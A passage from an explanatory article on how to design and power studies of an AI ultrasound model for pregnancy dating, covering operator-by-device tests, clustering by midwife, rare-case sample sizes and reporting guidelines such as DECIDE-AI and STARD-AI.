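| 4 | Midwife, handheld | 6.1 days | Compared with test 1: the total loss in real use |

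If the error in test 1 is much larger than the developers reported, neither the midwives nor the handheld can be the cause. The women may differ from those in the developers' study, the reference standard may be less accurate, or the hospital's machine may be a make that was not in the model's training data. The service should resolve this before going further, and it can often run this test cheaply on stored scans.

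In these results, the handheld adds 0.5 days for sonographers, and the midwives add 0.4 days on the hospital machine. If the two effects simply added up, midwives with handhelds would have an error of 4.9 days. The actual error is 6.1, so there is an interaction:

interaction = (6.1 − 4.4) − (4.5 − 4.0) = 1.2 days

More than half of the total loss of 2.1 days therefore arises only when a midwife uses the handheld probe. More practice with that probe or a better probe might remove this part of the loss.

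In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) had 14 novices and 10 experienced trainee doctors record a heart view with and without AI assistance. Surprisingly, they report better images only for the experienced group. But one improvement can be statistically significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size, so a study has to test the difference between them directly.

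### Scanning each woman four times

One midwife and one sonographer each scan the same woman with both devices. A set of sweeps takes about a minute, so all four scans fit in one visit. This design avoids the main problem with the published pregnancy-scan comparison, in which midwives and sonographers scanned different women and only some women had sweeps with both devices.

The table gives the order for interpreting the tests, but the order of scanning should be random, so that practice on the same woman doesn't favour the later tests. Four sequences are enough: 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Across them, each test appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. A computer randomly assigns each woman to a sequence.

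Randomizing the order of scans doesn't help if the first scan affects the second more in one order than in the other. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise against designs in which groups switch between conditions when effects might carry over. A midwife who has seen the fetal head on the hospital machine could use that knowledge with the handheld, and she would gain less from the reverse order. Hiding the live image reduces this risk, but some carry-over is permanent. Trost and colleagues suggest a crossover group to measure how much AI guidance adds, but a novice who scans with guidance first may keep what she has learned, so separate groups of novices would be safer for that question.

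Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple effect takes twice as many women, because the interaction combines four measurements instead of two. Suppose 192 women take part, and the model's error varies between repeat sets of sweeps in the same woman with a standard deviation of 4 days. The 95% interval then extends about 0.8 days either side of the estimate for the handheld's effect when sonographers scan, and about 1.1 days for the interaction. If the handheld affects some midwives more than others, the interaction's interval will be wider and the test will need more women.

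When an examination can't be repeated because it involves radiation or discomfort, researchers can assign each patient at random to one of the four tests. This still makes the groups similar on average, but it needs many more patients.

### When fewer tests are enough

A service that only has to decide whether to start using the model can run test 4 alone. If midwives with handhelds do well enough, the causes of the remaining error hardly matter. If they don't, the other tests become worth running. A hospital whose sonographers are switching to handhelds needs only tests 1 and 2.

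Test 3 is needed even though rural clinics will never own a hospital machine. Without it, the service in the example would attribute 0.5 days of the loss to the probe and 1.6 days to the midwives, and might spend its money on training. If it dropped test 2 instead, it would attribute 0.4 days to the midwives and 1.7 days to the probe, and might buy better probes. Both calculations are correct, but in each case the service would miss the other remedy.

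Three tests are enough if the service can change only one thing. If it has already bought the handhelds, it only needs to know how much their results would improve with more skilled operators, which it can learn by comparing tests 2 and 4.

### How many rare cases to collect

The model's second task, flagging a fetus that isn't head down, needs a different calculation because the finding is rare. In the study by Gomes and colleagues, the model found all 21 such cases in midwives' sweeps, but the lower limit of the 95% interval for sensitivity was only 84%. When a model finds all n cases, the exact limit is

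lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

A model with a true sensitivity of 84% would find all 21 cases about 2.5% of the time, so finding all 21 doesn't rule out a sensitivity that low. For the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 95%, the model would have to find 72 out of 72 cases.

Planning for only 72 cases would be too few, because even a very good model will often miss one. The table shows how many cases the service needs to allow for some misses, and how often a model with a true sensitivity of 99% would pass. The last column assumes that 4% of fetuses aren't head down near birth.

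| Misses allowed | Cases needed for a 95% lower limit | Chance that a 99% sensitive model passes | Women to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 49% | 1,800 |
| 1 | 110 | 70% | 2,750 |
| 2 | 142 | 83% | 3,550 |

Few services could scan 3,550 women for one test. It is cheaper to invite women whose fetus a sonographer has already found in another position, and mix them with other women so that the midwives don't know which are which. The service only has to run test 4 on these extra women.

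Inviting known cases distorts the predictive values. With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, 95% of flags would be correct if half the women had the finding, but only 44% at the natural rate of 4%. The invited cases may also be easier than usual if doubtful ones never reach a sonographer.

### Why more midwives help more than more women

Scans of two women by the same midwife aren't fully independent evidence about midwives in general, because a midwife who tends to tilt the probe will probably tilt it for both. *Intra- and Inter-Operator Reliability of Internal Jugular Vein Ultrasound Image Acquisition* (Tamura, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of pattern in two nurses who were new to ultrasound. Each nurse's repeat images of a neck vein had good to excellent reliability, while reliability between the two nurses ranged from moderate to excellent.

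The within-operator correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. If each operator scans m patients, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of scans by the design effect gives the number of independent scans that would carry the same information. If three midwives each scan 64 women and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15, so the 192 scans carry as much information as about 46 independent ones.

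| Midwives | Women each | Total scans | Design effect | Equivalent independent scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 192 | 4.15 | 46 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 10.95 | 55 |
| 12 | 16 | 192 | 1.75 | 110 |
| 24 | 8 | 192 | 1.35 | 142 |

Tripling the number of women adds very little, but spreading the same 192 women over 12 midwives more than doubles the information. The variance of the average result shows why. With k midwives and a total variance of σ² for single scans, it is

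variance = σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(k × m)]

Scanning more women per midwife shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from the midwives' habits, which average out only with more midwives. With a within-midwife correlation of 0.05, three midwives can never provide more information than 60 independent scans, however many women they scan.

An uneven workload makes this worse. Cook, Bruckner and colleagues (2012), in *Clustering in surgical trials*, account for it by replacing m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total sample size. If the three midwives scanned 150, 30 and 12 women, the 192 scans would give about as much information as 27 independent scans. The service should therefore cap the number of scans per midwife.

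The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered to whole clinics or programmes. In the surgical trials that Cook and colleagues analysed, differences between surgeons explained at most 4% of the variation in patients' general quality of life after a year, but typically 39% of the variation in operating time. Image quality depends directly on the operator's hands, so it may behave more like operating time. At a correlation of 0.2, the three midwives' 192 scans would give only as much information as about 14 independent scans. A small pilot study with several midwives would probably give only a rough estimate of the correlation.

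Clustering weakens a comparison of devices much less than a comparison of operators. When the same midwife uses both probes, her habits largely cancel out. Cook and colleagues give a design effect of 1 − ρ for comparisons within the same surgeon, so such a study needs slightly fewer patients than a standard calculation suggests. The full design effect applies when comparing midwives who have eight hours of training with experienced sonographers, because the same person can't be in both groups. That comparison also needs several sonographers, because a single one may be unusually good.

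Even comparing devices takes more than a few operators if a new device suits some people better than others. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) shows this for doctors who each read the same scans from two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a study needed 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients weren't enough. These doctors interpreted images rather than making them, but the same reasoning applies to midwives. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and say that conclusions from studies with fewer should be limited to the people who took part.

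A reasonable plan for the dating test would be to have 12 midwives scanning 16 women each and six sonographers scanning 32 each. The analysis should also correct for the small number of operators, as Hemming and Taljaard recommend when there are fewer than about 40 groups.

The rare cases are clustered too. If three midwives scanned 24 cases each and the model found all 72, the design effect would be 2.15, so the 72 cases would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The lower limit would be roughly 89%, not 95%. Hemming and Taljaard warn that design effects can be unreliable for rare outcomes and small samples, so a simulation would be better than this calculation.

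### Keeping adaptation images out of the test

If the midwives' results are too poor, the developers may want to retrain the model on handheld images. The service should recruit separate women for this from the start, and use all of a woman's scans for either retraining or testing, not both. Some midwives should also collect images only for retraining. Otherwise the model could learn the scanning habits of the midwives who later test it, and the test results would be better than they would be with new midwives.

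Running the frozen and adapted models on the same test scans isolates the effect of retraining. The comparison should cover all four tests, because retraining can make a model better on the handheld but worse on the hospital machine. Developers should run it only once, because if they try ten versions and keep the one that does best on the test scans, they have used those scans for development and need scans from new women to get an unbiased result.

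A US rule from June 2026 makes part of this compulsory for software that measures structures in medical images and has a pre-approved plan for updates. The rule, eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires test data to be independent of the development data and to include enough cases from each important type of image acquisition to give a confidence interval for each.

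### What to fix before the first scan

Researchers who settle the details of a test after seeing the results can easily choose ones that make the model look better, even without meaning to, so the service should publish its choices in advance. The last column of this table compares these choices with DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

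| Choice | The service's plan | Does DECIDE-AI require studies to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One version, with no updates until the last scan | Yes, along with any changes during the study |
| Preprocessing | Same scale for every frame, proportions kept | Yes |
| Operating threshold | Set on other women's scans | Not by name |
| Margin | Midwives with handhelds at most 1.5 days worse than sonographers with hospital machines | Not by name |
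| Number of midwives | 12, with at most 16 women each | Yes, including how researchers chose the number |
| Training | Eight hours, with practice scans left out of the analysis | Yes |
| Retries | At most two repeats of a failed sweep, all recorded | Partly, as adherence to the intended procedure |
| Missing results | Output rate reported, and every woman without a result referred for a full scan | Yes, for missing or poor-quality images |
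| Main group | Midwives with handhelds | Yes, as the intended users and patients |

The margin limits how much accuracy the model can lose when the operator and device change from its best conditions to midwives using handhelds. In the example, the loss of 2.1 days exceeds the margin. The service should also compare the model with its current method of dating pregnancies, because a model that exceeds the margin could still be a large improvement on asking women about their last period.

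The number of retries matters because study staff may have more patience than staff in a busy clinic. If midwives can repeat a sweep until the software accepts it, the output rate will look almost perfect. The analysis should treat missing results the way clinics will, because this choice can change sensitivity considerably, as it did in the Glasgow heart study.

Naming one main group prevents a good result in an easier group from hiding a poor one among midwives with handhelds. It also limits false findings. If the researchers tested eight independent subgroups in which no real difference existed, they would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level.

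### What the guidelines leave open

The four tests are diagnostic accuracy studies in which the midwives can't see the model's results, so they fall under STARD-AI. DECIDE-AI formally applies later, once the results influence care. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* dates STARD-AI to September 2025. According to the checklist in *AUDIT-AI*, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new, four are revised and the rest come from the general STARD guideline of 2015. The 2015 guideline already required researchers to report the intended use of the test, whether they had chosen the threshold in advance, how they chose the sample size, and how they handled missing and inconclusive results.

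Following a reporting guideline doesn't make a study good. Vasey and colleagues say their guideline sets minimum standards for reporting and isn't meant to guide how researchers run a study. For example, researchers who didn't examine learning curves can comply by reporting that and explaining why, and a study with three midwives could comply too.

The experts behind DECIDE-AI also disagreed about changing the software during a study. Vasey and colleagues accept changes in early evaluations if researchers make them safely and report them, but consider them questionable in comparative trials unless the protocol allows for them. In the four tests, if the developers updated the model between the sonographers' scans and the midwives', researchers couldn't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the operator. Running one version on all the stored sweeps at the end avoids this problem.

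Some US regulations go further than the reporting guidelines. For software that guides image acquisition, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025) requires performance results from representative users and patients, and evidence that user training works. The rule for retinal software, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, comes closest to requiring the four tests, because manufacturers must evaluate how performance varies with both the user and the camera. They must also report confidence intervals, and can't treat several images from one patient as independent without justification. But the rule doesn't explicitly require them to test every combination of user and camera, so a manufacturer might test several users with one camera and several cameras with one user, and miss that novices do badly with the cheapest camera.
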